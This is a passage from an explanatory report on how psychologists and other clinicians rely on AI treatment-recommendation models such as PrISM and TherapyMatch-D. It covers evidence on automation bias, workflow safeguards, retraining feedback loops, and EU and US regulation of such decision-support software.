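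The same review's experimental evidence of the bias comes from studies of physicians. Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

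Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied autism diagnosis, a task closer to mental health care. They gave 21 clinicians the records of real children and asked whether each child had autism. For half the cases, the researchers' own software underlined the relevant behaviour in the text and suggested an answer. Clinicians still in training were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians did about as well in both situations (56% and 67%). Both groups' confidence was high either way.

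The contrast is large, but the published percentages imply that the trainees' 0% comes from only four decisions. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such experiments, also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. This matters in NHS Talking Therapies, where many of the staff who assess patients are only a few years into the job.

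Experiments on the general public probably overstate automation bias among clinicians. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. People who are paid by the task have an incentive to accept suggestions quickly.

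The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A psychologist who is short of time and must reread a long application before rejecting a suggestion has a similar reason to accept it.

Clinicians sometimes accept recommendations they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper contrasts this with *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied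 more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but mostly relied on themselves. Relying on themselves protects patients from the model's errors but also loses much of the model's help.

### Advice that matches the clinician's own view

Psychologists seem to judge a recommendation partly by whether they already agree with it. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the AI's recommendations matched their own judgement.

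This is reasonable up to a point, because a suggestion that contradicts an experienced psychologist is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with her. But accepting advice she already agrees with changes nothing for the patient. If the psychologist in the opening example accepted only the suggestions that matched her own choice, she would choose correctly for 75 patients, the same number as without the model. The model could improve her decisions only in the 17 cases where it is right and she is wrong, and she is least inclined to accept its suggestion in those cases.

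Agreement is an even worse reason to trust a model that was trained to predict clinicians' choices. PrISM learned from the choices of the clinic's own psychologists, so a psychologist there will find that it usually agrees with her. She may come to trust it because of that agreement, which has nothing to do with whether patients recover.

Clinicians' response also depends on who they think wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice written by an AI with advice written by experts. They could not tell which was which, but 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, regardless of who actually wrote it. Some psychologists may therefore discount a good recommendation just because a computer produced it.

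### Five psychologists try PrISM

Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists on the screening team at Internetpsykiatrien, for up to an hour each, while they tried out PrISM. The psychologists thought aloud as they looked at the records of four fictional patients, decided what to recommend, asked PrISM for its prediction and explored the explanation. Besides John, the patients were Jane, who was depressed and socially anxious; Susan, who was depressed and worried constantly; and Mark, who was afraid of bridges and heights.

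The researchers describe trust as developing in four stages. The clinicians first had a reason to be interested. Four of the five already used generative AI privately, and they hoped that PrISM would save time and be more consistent than people. Next they tried to work out how it reached its predictions, then weighed those predictions against their own reading of the record. Finally, they decided when, if ever, they would rely on it. The interview guide raised these topics in much the same order, so the sequence may partly reflect the questions.

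The psychologists kept mixing up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the violin plots correctly, looking at where the thick part lay and how far the shape spread. One psychologist thought a probability of 70% might be enough if the spread was small, and wanted the team to review any case where the shapes overlapped too much.

That is a sensible rule for deciding which cases deserve more time. It would probably have little effect on the choice of treatment, because in a clear case the psychologist would usually have chosen the same programme anyway.

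Mark's case shows how an explanation can help. His questionnaire totals were all low, and several psychologists found his case hard to interpret. PrISM suggested the specific phobia programme, mainly because he had answered yes when asked whether he had a phobia. "So, they answered yes. Oh, didn't see that," one psychologist said. The explanation drew attention to an answer they had overlooked and could check for themselves, which is a better reason to change one's mind than a chart that merely looks plausible.

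The psychologists were less satisfied when PrISM listed a background variable among its reasons. They wanted to know why the variable mattered, which a correlation could not explain. Kelly and colleagues suggest letting the user alter one answer to see how the prediction changes. That would show more clearly how PrISM works, but not whether the variable has anything to do with the patient's illness.

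Some of the comments sound like early automation bias, or like the preference for agreement that Bashkirova and Krpan found. One psychologist, undecided about Jane, adopted PrISM's prediction early on. The same psychologist had doubts about the factors PrISM counted against a specific phobia but said this "doesn't make me trust the model less". Another said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," then wondered whether both might be wrong.

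### Why they would trust it only for screening

None of the five wanted PrISM to make the final choice. They could imagine using it before the interview to send clear cases straight through and leave more time for difficult ones. One said it thinks like a screener but not like a clinician, and that they would not trust it to make a diagnosis.

Their main objection was that PrISM cannot read what applicants write. One psychologist thought John's case would need a review, because what he wrote might make the decision clear or reveal a problem that the questionnaires had missed. Another pointed out that an applicant might mention in the text a reason the clinic could not help them. If nobody read it, the applicant would talk about painful matters in an hour-long interview and then be refused.

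The clinicians also wanted to be sure the system would catch a high risk of suicide, and one noted that it does not show how severe a disorder is. Another was fairly comfortable with a model that "confirms and does not reject" but thought it would be wrong to let an automatic answer limit anyone's access to treatment. An unnecessary interview wastes time, but a wrong refusal might leave someone without help and give the clinic no chance to notice the mistake.

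These limits are sound, but the interviews are weak evidence that the psychologists would rely on PrISM correctly. Unlike Jacobs and colleagues, the researchers did not plant wrong suggestions, and they did not count how often anyone changed a decision for better or worse. They also gave the psychologists no figures on PrISM's performance, so any trust the psychologists developed came from the display and four cases. Anthony Kelly, who conducted the interviews, had designed both PrISM and its interface, and it is harder to criticise a system in front of the person who built it.

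### Patients and clinicians in TherapyMatch-D

The doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence for Psychological Treatment Selection* (Lees, 2025) comes closer to everyday practice. It reports interviews with 12 clinicians and seven patients from the TherapyMatch-D trial, which tests a program that recommends CBT, counselling or "either". Six of the clinicians and four of the patients were at sites that used the program's recommendations.

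All six clinicians found the program quick and easy to use, and most said it led to fuller conversations. One admitted that they normally discussed only the therapy that seemed best, but said the program prompted them to explain both. A patient described "a three-way conversation between myself, the therapist and the algorithm". Patients and clinicians agreed that the patient still had the final say. One patient in the comparison group, who answered an online survey, reported having had hardly any say.

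All four patients whose clinicians had used the program were more optimistic about therapy after the assessment, although three had been sceptical beforehand. In the comparison group, one became more optimistic and four did not change. Lees cites research linking such optimism to better engagement and results.

If the difference is real, the program could help patients by making the choice of treatment look well founded, even when its recommendations are no better than chance. The trial cannot separate this effect from the benefit of a better match, because the comparison group receives no recommendation. Separating them would require a third group that receives sham recommendations, which would be hard to justify ethically.

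The groups are far too small for firm conclusions. Only 11 of the 354 patients then in the trial returned a consent form for the interviews. Lees approached only clinicians who had recruited at least one patient, which excluded anyone who disliked the program enough to avoid it. Interviews averaged 15 minutes for patients in the program group and seven in the other group, so the program group had more time to mention positive things. Jaime Delgadillo, one of the thesis's two supervisors, helped develop the program.

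The clinicians' confidence is harder to interpret than their enthusiasm for shared decisions. Five of the six felt more confident in their choices, sometimes even when the tool recommended "either" treatment, as it will for most patients. One reasoned that "either" meant they couldn't go wrong, but three others found that answer frustrating after entering all the data.

"Either" gives some information, because it means the model predicts no clear difference. But in earlier tests this model predicted improvement only moderately better than chance, so it may well miss differences that exist. One clinician compared the program to an extra supervision session and said that its result let patients go onto the waiting list without the usual meeting. In such a case the recommendation has replaced a second human opinion, and the clinician's added confidence should be based on more than ease of use.

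Other comments suggest that clinicians kept their own judgement. One clinician mentioned facts that the program does not consider, such as whether a patient had disliked CBT before or would struggle with homework. Lees does not report how often the recommendation changed anyone's mind, or how often a clinician or patient rejected it.

### Limbic's survey of clinicians' workload

A tool can also make the work easier without affecting the choice. Mircea and colleagues, who work for Limbic, surveyed 131 practitioners at nine NHS Talking Therapies services about the company's referral chatbot. Each practitioner rated some recent assessments done with the chatbot's report and others done without it, all on scales from 0 to 6.

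| Average rating | With the report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing during assessments | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Ease of the tasks | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Mental load | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Practitioners mainly felt better prepared and more able to finish on time. This is plausible because patients who come by other routes often have only a few lines of notes. A plain online form with the same questionnaires might provide much of this benefit without AI. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the two routes, and those comfortable with a chatbot may be easier to assess.

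The survey did not measure whether patients recovered. The published paper reports only associations, but the company's web summary, *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness*, claims that the product "improves clinician wellbeing". The survey cannot show whether less tired practitioners have more attention for checking a suggested diagnosis or are glad not to check it.

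### More trust without better judgement

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an experiment published in October 2026, shows how people can trust an AI without judging its advice well. Participants answered a question with two options, and an AI then always recommended the option they had not chosen, so it was right only when their first answer was wrong. The researchers presented the AI to some participants as socially perceptive.

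| Participants who switched to the AI's answer | Neutral presentation | Socially perceptive presentation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| When the AI was wrong | 24.2% | 32.3% |

With the neutral presentation, people followed good and bad advice almost equally often. The friendlier presentation made them follow both more often. About 64% of all first answers were correct. If that share was the same in both groups, roughly 58% of the final answers were correct with either presentation. In that case, trusting the AI more did not improve accuracy, and both groups would have done better to ignore it.

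An explanation can have the same effect if it makes every recommendation more convincing. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate. To help, an explanation has to make bad recommendations less convincing than good ones. For example, it might show a psychologist that PrISM's suggestion for John depends heavily on his answer to a question he misunderstood.

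The interviews could not establish whether PrISM's plots and lists of reasons do this. To find out, researchers would have to show psychologists good and bad suggestions, with and without the explanations, and count how often the psychologists followed each. The researchers would first have to decide which suggestions were bad, and they could not determine that from the clinic's past choices.

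## How can the work be arranged so that the clinician really decides?

No trial appears to have compared complete workflows for using a treatment model, so the evidence for any arrangement comes from experiments on single steps, mostly in other fields. The best-supported step is to have the clinician write down a choice before seeing the model's. She also needs information about the patient that the model lacks, which in John's case comes mainly from what he writes and from the interview.

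### Checks before the model runs

Both Danish models divide 100% among four programmes for every applicant, so someone first has to establish that John is safe and that the clinic can treat him.

In the TherapyMatch-D trial, the therapist, rather than the program, judges eligibility and safety. Under the protocol by Gonzalez Salas Duhne and colleagues, patients are ineligible for high-intensity therapy if they are at highly acute risk of suicide or if their drug or alcohol use would interfere with therapy. The therapist also reviews the questionnaires at the assessment and at every later session, and follows the service's ordinary safety procedures if an answer is worrying.

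Internetpsykiatrien could set its software to give no suggestion until a psychologist confirms having read the PHQ-9 item on self-harm and the applicant's own text. According to his profile, John does not feel hopeless, but he relies on his evening drinks to cope and worries about where this will lead. The form's alcohol limit would not exclude him, but a psychologist might want to ask about his drinking. Somebody would have to read every application, which would remove part of the time saving that the clinic's psychologists hoped for. The argument for the check doesn't depend on an experiment, because neither model has any output for danger or unsuitability.

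### Writing down a choice first

Suppose John tells the interviewer that he was diagnosed with anxiety at school and that his mood sank only after he stopped going out. Before opening PrISM, the psychologist writes "panic programme" and gives this history as the reason.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order on student teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom situations, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. They were given advice labelled as coming from an AI, half of it deliberately wrong. Seventy-two answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answers, while 76 others saw the advice from the start. The table shows how often the final plan and reason both matched an expert panel's answer.

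| Advice | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |

Answering first gained 16 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost one when it was right. By these figures, answering first helps overall unless the advice is right more than about 94% of the time. But the loss is uncertain, and its 95% interval includes a loss of about 12 points. With a loss that large, answering first would help overall only if the advice were right less than about 57% of the time.

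Specialists can become too attached to a first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who had to give their own answers before seeing an AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. Answering first took no extra time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answers from the start gained only slightly in accuracy, because they adopted its errors too.

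Seeing the AI's opinion first may even have helped physicians in one trial. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

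The best time to show the model's suggestion probably depends on whether the model chooses better than the clinician. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so relying on it early did them little harm. Nobody has shown that PrISM chooses better for patients than the psychologists it copies, so a clinic loses little by showing its suggestion late. The form could ask the psychologist to divide 100 points among the programmes, perhaps 65 for panic disorder and 35 for depression. This might make it easier for her to change her mind, and it seems worth testing.

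The model should also not see the psychologist's note. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen them and in 48% when it had, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. PrISM cannot copy the psychologist in this way because it takes only answers from the application form, but a language model that reads the whole patient record could.

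If PrISM's suggestion appears only after the interview, it can't help the psychologist decide what to ask. Before the interview, the software could avoid naming a programme and only point out unusual answers, such as the "yes" to a phobia that several psychologists missed in Mark's record.

### A ranked list or a single answer

Maekawa and colleagues set out their advice on overlapping ranges as a flowchart with four steps. The clinician uses her own knowledge only at the fourth, when she considers how competing disorders affect each other's treatment. For a patient like case 3, whose range for depression did not overlap with any other, the procedure ends before that step. A safer version would have the clinician write down her choice first and apply the fourth step to every patient. For John, she would consider whether his low mood would stop him from doing the exercises in the panic programme.

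The wording on the screen can also mislead the clinician. Maekawa and colleagues describe the output as the "ranked probabilities of having each of the four disorders", but the network learned to predict which disorder the clinic treated. A patient can have both depression and panic disorder, yet the two probabilities could not add up to more than 100%. A clinician who read "depression 34%" as a diagnosis might conclude that John probably isn't depressed. "Clinicians chose the depression programme for 34 of 100 patients with similar answers" would be harder to misread.

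Unlike a single answer, a ranked list shows the psychologist a second reasonable option. But it rarely gives her a reason to reconsider her own choice, because the clinic's choice was among the network's first two suggestions for 90% of patients. The list is more useful as a warning when her choice ranks third or fourth. Neither Danish team has tested whether psychologists choose better with a list than with a single answer.

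### When to give no recommendation

TherapyMatch-D gives no recommendation for about 70% of patients, whereas PrISM always produces one, however close the probabilities are.

Kelly and colleagues propose a traffic light for clinicians who have no time to study violin plots. It would use conformal prediction, a method that replaces the single suggestion with a set of programmes. The clinic would take patients whose records were not used in training and look up the probability PrISM gave to the programme each of them entered. It would then find the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. If the cut-off were 20%, the set for each new patient would contain every programme with a probability of at least 20%. As long as new patients resemble the earlier ones, the set will contain the clinicians' choice about 90% of the time.

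A set with one programme would get a green light, a set with several would get amber, and an empty set would get red. With invented probabilities of 58% for panic disorder and 34% for depression, John would get amber. At least one patient in eight would need a set of two or more programmes, because PrISM's first suggestion matches the clinic's choice for only 77.5% of patients.

The red light could never appear with a cut-off of 20%, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is at least 25%. An applicant who suited none of the programmes could even get a green light. Green would mean that clinicians usually choose that programme for applicants who give such answers, which doesn't show that the choice is safe or likely to help.

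Withholding a recommendation can also affect the decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI withheld some of its predictions and clinicians were told so. Withholding them undid part of the harm that wrong predictions had done to treatment decisions. But the clinicians also missed more problems and undertreated more often than when they worked without any AI. This effect appeared among clinicians who were new to AI but not among experienced ones, so training may reduce it.

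*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats the rule for when a system gives advice as a design decision separate from the quality of the advice. When there is no recommendation, the screen should at least show why. "Clinicians were divided over patients like this" and "too few earlier patients gave these answers" call for different responses, and a blank space might suggest that nothing is wrong.

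### The conversation with John

In TherapyMatch-D, the recommendation is one part of a shared decision. Therapists attend about three hours of training that covers how to explain a recommendation while taking the patient's preferences into account. The program shows them a script for this. Patients may refuse the recommendation, choose another high-intensity therapy if the service offers one, or switch later.

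John's psychologist might tell him that either problem would be a reasonable place to start, and ask which one interferes more with his life. It would be sensible for her to hear his answer before mentioning the model, for the same reason that she wrote down her own choice first. This takes a few minutes of an hour-long interview.

How a clinician uses the software may also affect how much patients trust her. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes two experiments with fictional consultations, in which people trusted a physician's decision less if an AI had suggested a diagnosis while the physician was still deciding than if it had only supplied extra analyses or images. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician. The examples involved medical imaging, so patients choosing a therapy may react differently. In the small TherapyMatch-D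 interview study, patients whose therapists used the program were, if anything, more hopeful.

### Recorded reasons and case conferences

In TherapyMatch-D, therapists are asked for a written reason only if they choose a treatment other than the recommended one. These reasons help researchers see what the program failed to take into account. But this arrangement also makes accepting the recommendation less work than rejecting it, and people correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting takes effort.

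Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that difference. At one minute per patient, this would have taken Internetpsykiatrien about 31 hours for the 1,845 people it offered treatment in 2025. The reason should refer to the patient, for example "panic attacks came first" or "he wants to drive again". "Agrees with PrISM" shouldn't count as a reason. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (2026), an article that presents a commercial assistant for psychologists, recommends that clinicians actively confirm or edit important output. A click on "confirm" is weaker evidence of a decision than a sentence about the patient, although busy staff may start to paste the same sentence every time.

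Internetpsykiatrien already takes unclear cases to a conference, which could also consider disagreements with the model. Letting the psychologist alone decide whether to refer these disagreements would be risky, because in the veterinary experiment, radiologists who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Sending every disagreement to the conference would take a lot of time. If PrISM's suggestion differed from the psychologist's choice for 22.5% of patients, the conference would get about 415 extra cases a year, or eight a week. Sending only the cases in which the model ranks the psychologist's choice third or fourth would reduce this to three or four a week, judging by the Bayesian network's test. Colleagues should hear about the patient and give their own views before they learn which programme the model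 suggested. They should also see a few randomly chosen cases in which the psychologist and the model agreed, because a misleading questionnaire can lead both to the same wrong choice.

### What to monitor

The TherapyMatch-D program stores the date, inputs and output each time somebody uses it. Gonzalez Salas Duhne and colleagues will calculate how closely each therapist's choices match the program's recommendations, including at the sites where therapists never see the recommendations. Comparing therapists who see the recommendations with those who don't will show how much the recommendations change their choices.

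A clinic without a comparison group can learn much of this if its psychologists write down their own choices before seeing PrISM's suggestions. Suppose two psychologists each see 100 patients, and each initially agrees with PrISM about 78 of them. Of the other 22 patients, one psychologist switches to PrISM's suggestion for 2 and the other switches for 20, so their override rates are 20% and 2%. Without the first choices, the clinic couldn't tell whether the psychologist with the 2% rate had switched often or had agreed with PrISM from the beginning. The figures for a single psychologist are also imprecise, since 20 overrides among 100 patients are compatible with a long-term rate of about 13% to 29%.

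The clinic should also compare override rates across patient groups. If psychologists override the suggestion for 30% of applicants with jobs but only 10% of those without, they may be listening more carefully to people with jobs. The difference could also have an innocent explanation, such as the model working less well for one group. The psychologists' written reasons would help show which explanation is right.

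Psychologists may reject suggestions mainly for complicated patients, and this confounding by indication makes it harder to compare outcomes after acceptance and after override. One solution is to hide the suggestion for a randomly chosen tenth of patients. At Internetpsykiatrien that would be about 185 people a year, too few to compare recovery rates but enough to show whether seeing PrISM's suggestion raises agreement from 78% to 89%. Patients would lose little, because there is no evidence yet that the suggestion helps them.

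The clinic also needs to watch who applies, because a new programme, a campaign or a change to the form can bring in people unlike those who applied from 2019 to 2022. A good model should become less certain about unfamiliar applicants, and Kelly and colleagues describe testing whether PrISM does this as an important next step. People who know that a model affects a decision can also change their behaviour to get the result they want, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. An applicant who reads online that a certain answer leads to rejection may give a different one, and both the model and the psychologist would then work from false information.

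### Retraining on the model's own advice

Suppose psychologists working alone would choose the same treatment as a model for 78 of 100 patients. Once they see the model's suggestions, they adopt them for half of the other 22. Agreement rises to 89%, although the model hasn't changed and there is no evidence that any patient is better off. A developer who tested the model on the new records could report an improvement of 11 percentage points.

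If the clinic then retrains the model on those records, the model partly learns its own advice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this a model feedback loop, in which the training data depend on decisions that earlier predictions influenced. The effect is easiest to see in 100 patients who all give the same answers as John, again with invented numbers:

| | Panic programme | Depression programme |
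|---|---|---|
| Psychologists alone | 60 | 40 |
| With a model that suggests panic disorder, half of the 40 switched | 80 | 20 |
| After retraining, three-quarters of the 40 switched | 90 | 10 |

The original model gives panic disorder 60%, so the psychologist can see that the choice is close. The retrained model gives it 80%. If psychologists still switched in half of the disagreements, the figure would stay at 80%. But a higher probability is more persuasive, and if they switch in three-quarters of the disagreements, the next version will give 90%. With a cut-off of 20%, this version would show a green light for such patients instead of an amber one, and psychologists would have less reason to discuss them. The probability would have risen even though the patients were the same and nobody had learned anything about which programme helps them.

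The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites research on such loops in which retraining a model on all past data was more robust than updating it with recent data alone. Including old records reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If Internetpsykiatrien combined PrISM's 1,068 original records with 1,845 new ones, and the model had changed 11% of the new decisions, about 7% of all the labels would still be the model's advice.

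A better remedy is to retrain on the choices that psychologists wrote down before seeing the suggestion. Even these choices may drift over the years as staff learn PrISM's usual suggestions. Hiding the suggestion for some patients would not entirely solve this, since the same psychologists treat them, but a growing gap between these patients' records and records from before PrISM would be a warning of drift.

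### Replacing the interview

Maekawa and colleagues want to automate parts of the screening to reduce interviewing. Judging by Internetpsykiatrien's figures for 2025, interviews that led to no offer of treatment wasted roughly 3,000 hours.

Neither Danish model could save those hours, because neither was trained to identify patients to refuse. A model trained on past refusals might do so, but it would create a worse feedback problem. If it wrongly refused John, he would not be interviewed, so the clinic would never record that he had been suitable, and his case would enter the next training set as a correct refusal.

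The psychologists at Internetpsykiatrien sensibly accepted automatic approval for an interview but not automatic rejection. Automatic approval saves them reading time but doesn't reduce the number of interviews. If the clinic automated refusals, a psychologist would need to interview a random sample of the people refused to find out how often the model was wrong. The same check would be useful for the fixed rules that already turn applicants away. At the rate of the form's first six months, interviewing one in ten of those applicants would mean about 40 interviews a year.

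A clinic might also skip the interview for applicants who seem clearly eligible, and let a psychologist approve the programme from the file. She would then have only the questionnaires, John's text and PrISM's suggestion. She wouldn't know that his mood sank only after he stopped going out, unless he had written it down. She also couldn't ask about disorders that the application form doesn't cover well, which is one purpose of the structured interview.

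*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, while the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A psychologist who works only from the file is in a weaker position than those radiologists, because nearly everything she knows about John, apart from his own text, is already in the model. She would still be allowed to override PrISM but would seldom have a reason to do so.

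A shorter interview would be a better compromise. The psychologist could leave out questions the form already covers and keep those about suicide risk, other disorders, the order in which the problems began and what John wants. Before adopting it, the clinic could give some applicants both versions, with different interviewers, and count how often the shorter one led to a different programme or missed a reason for refusal.

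## Who is legally responsible for the final choice?

Suppose a company sells Internetpsykiatrien a recommender similar to PrISM. In January 2027 the recommender ranks the panic programme first for John, the psychologist accepts the suggestion, and by week six his PHQ-9 score has risen from 15 to 22. Under Danish, English or Illinois rules, the psychologist would be legally responsible for her clinical judgement, and the company and the clinic would each have their own duties. But if another competent psychologist could reasonably have made the same choice, probably nobody would owe John compensation just because it turned out badly. He would have a stronger claim if someone had left out a necessary step, such as asking about suicidal thoughts or responding when his scores rose.

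### Medical-device rules in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a disease. That definition covers a program that uses a patient's symptoms to rank therapies, but not one that only books the patient's interview.

Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least risk class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration in health. A therapy recommender would probably be in class IIa, although a regulator could ask for a higher class because of the risk of suicide. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before the company can sell it. The company must also collect clinical evidence, monitor the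 device's performance after sale and report serious incidents.

The evidence a decision support tool needs depends on the claims made about it. A test like PrISM's could support a claim that the tool predicts psychologists' choices, but not an advertising claim that it helps more patients recover.

Internetpsykiatrien could also build the software itself. A hospital may use its own device without a notified body's assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital then takes on much of the manufacturer's responsibility.

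### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment, so a class IIa recommender qualifies. The duties that come with this label have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. The August 2028 date therefore applies to software that helps choose John's programme. (This could still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed lower risk classes for some medical software.)

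The listed sensitive uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. If Internetpsykiatrien used the software to refuse applicants, the earlier date would probably apply. The clinic would also have to tell applicants about the system and assess its effect on their fundamental rights.

The new rules will cover software already in use only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recommender sold to the Danish clinic in 2027 might therefore operate for more than three years before the high-risk duties applied to it. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new records would count as a significant change.

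Once the duties apply, Article 14 will require the company to design the software so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a suggestion. PrISM's display already helps with some of this, but psychologists would also need figures on the software's performance.

Article 26 covers the clinic, which the Act calls the deployer. The clinic will have to follow the company's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic that gave a trainee five minutes per applicant could hardly show that she had enough support to oversee the system. If the clinic has reason to think the software endangers patients, it must stop using it and inform the company and the authorities. An employed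 psychologist has no separate duty under Article 26, but a psychologist in private practice would be the deployer herself.

The Commission may reduce the company's duties before they take effect. By August 2027 it must specify where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit the matching AI Act requirements. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26.

In January 2027, John would not be able to rely on either article. The European Union currently requires companies and clinics to take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

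### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow for health data. The clinic would need John's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

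A psychologist approved John's programme, so a human appears to have made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar situation in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would lack protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender usually could not.

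The same reasoning could apply to a therapy recommender. If the company ran the model on its own servers and psychologists almost always followed it, the company might be making an automated decision about John. If the clinic ran the model, the clinic would be responsible. No court appears to have ruled this way, and the choice between two free programmes may not affect John as seriously as being refused a loan. Refusing him any treatment would be a clearer case, and European data protection authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect.

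Those authorities also expect the person in the process to have the competence and authority to change the decision and to consider all the relevant information. A high rate of agreement with the AI's suggestions does not prove that a psychologist failed to meet these expectations, because she may have reached the same conclusions herself. A choice she wrote down before seeing the suggestion would be good evidence in her favour.

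In *Artificial Intelligence in mental healthcare*, Gooding, van Kolfschooten and Centola (2024) count systems that trigger actions without requiring input as professional decision support. If Internetpsykiatrien's software enrolled John in the panic programme on its own, the clinic would find it very hard to avoid Article 22.

### The American test for decision support

In the United States, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final guidance but not binding. The table applies the guidance to a recommender like PrISM.

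| Criterion | Would the recommender meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body | Yes, because it uses questionnaire answers |
| It works with medical information | Mostly, but the company would have to justify inputs such as source of income |
| It supports a health professional's decision and does not dictate it | Yes, if it gives a ranked list |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Doubtful |

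Psychologists count as health professionals for this purpose. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.

In January 2026 the FDA decided not to enforce its device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA officials stressed at a town hall in March that the four criteria have not changed (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The new policy would not cover a program that recommended only CBT if counselling were also appropriate for the patient.

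The fourth criterion is the hardest for a therapy recommender to meet. The FDA advises developers to explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients the data came from and how well it performed. For each patient, the professional should also see which information the software used and what was missing.

In one of the FDA's examples, which is close to John's case, software ranks treatments for depression by comparing the patient's record with a database of clinical studies. The FDA considers it a device because the clinician cannot read the full studies and is not told which ones best match the patient. In a parallel example, software that ranks cancer drugs is not regulated because it gives the clinician the full studies and identifies the best matches.

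No such studies support a clinician-choice model, because it is based on what psychologists at one clinic chose for earlier patients. An accurate label would have to include this.

The test also concerns what the developer enables the clinician to do, not what she actually does, so the software would not become a device just because the psychologist approved its suggestion after five seconds. The FDA recognises automation bias and excludes urgent decisions because they leave too little time for review, but John's intake is not urgent.

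### Illinois regulates the therapist

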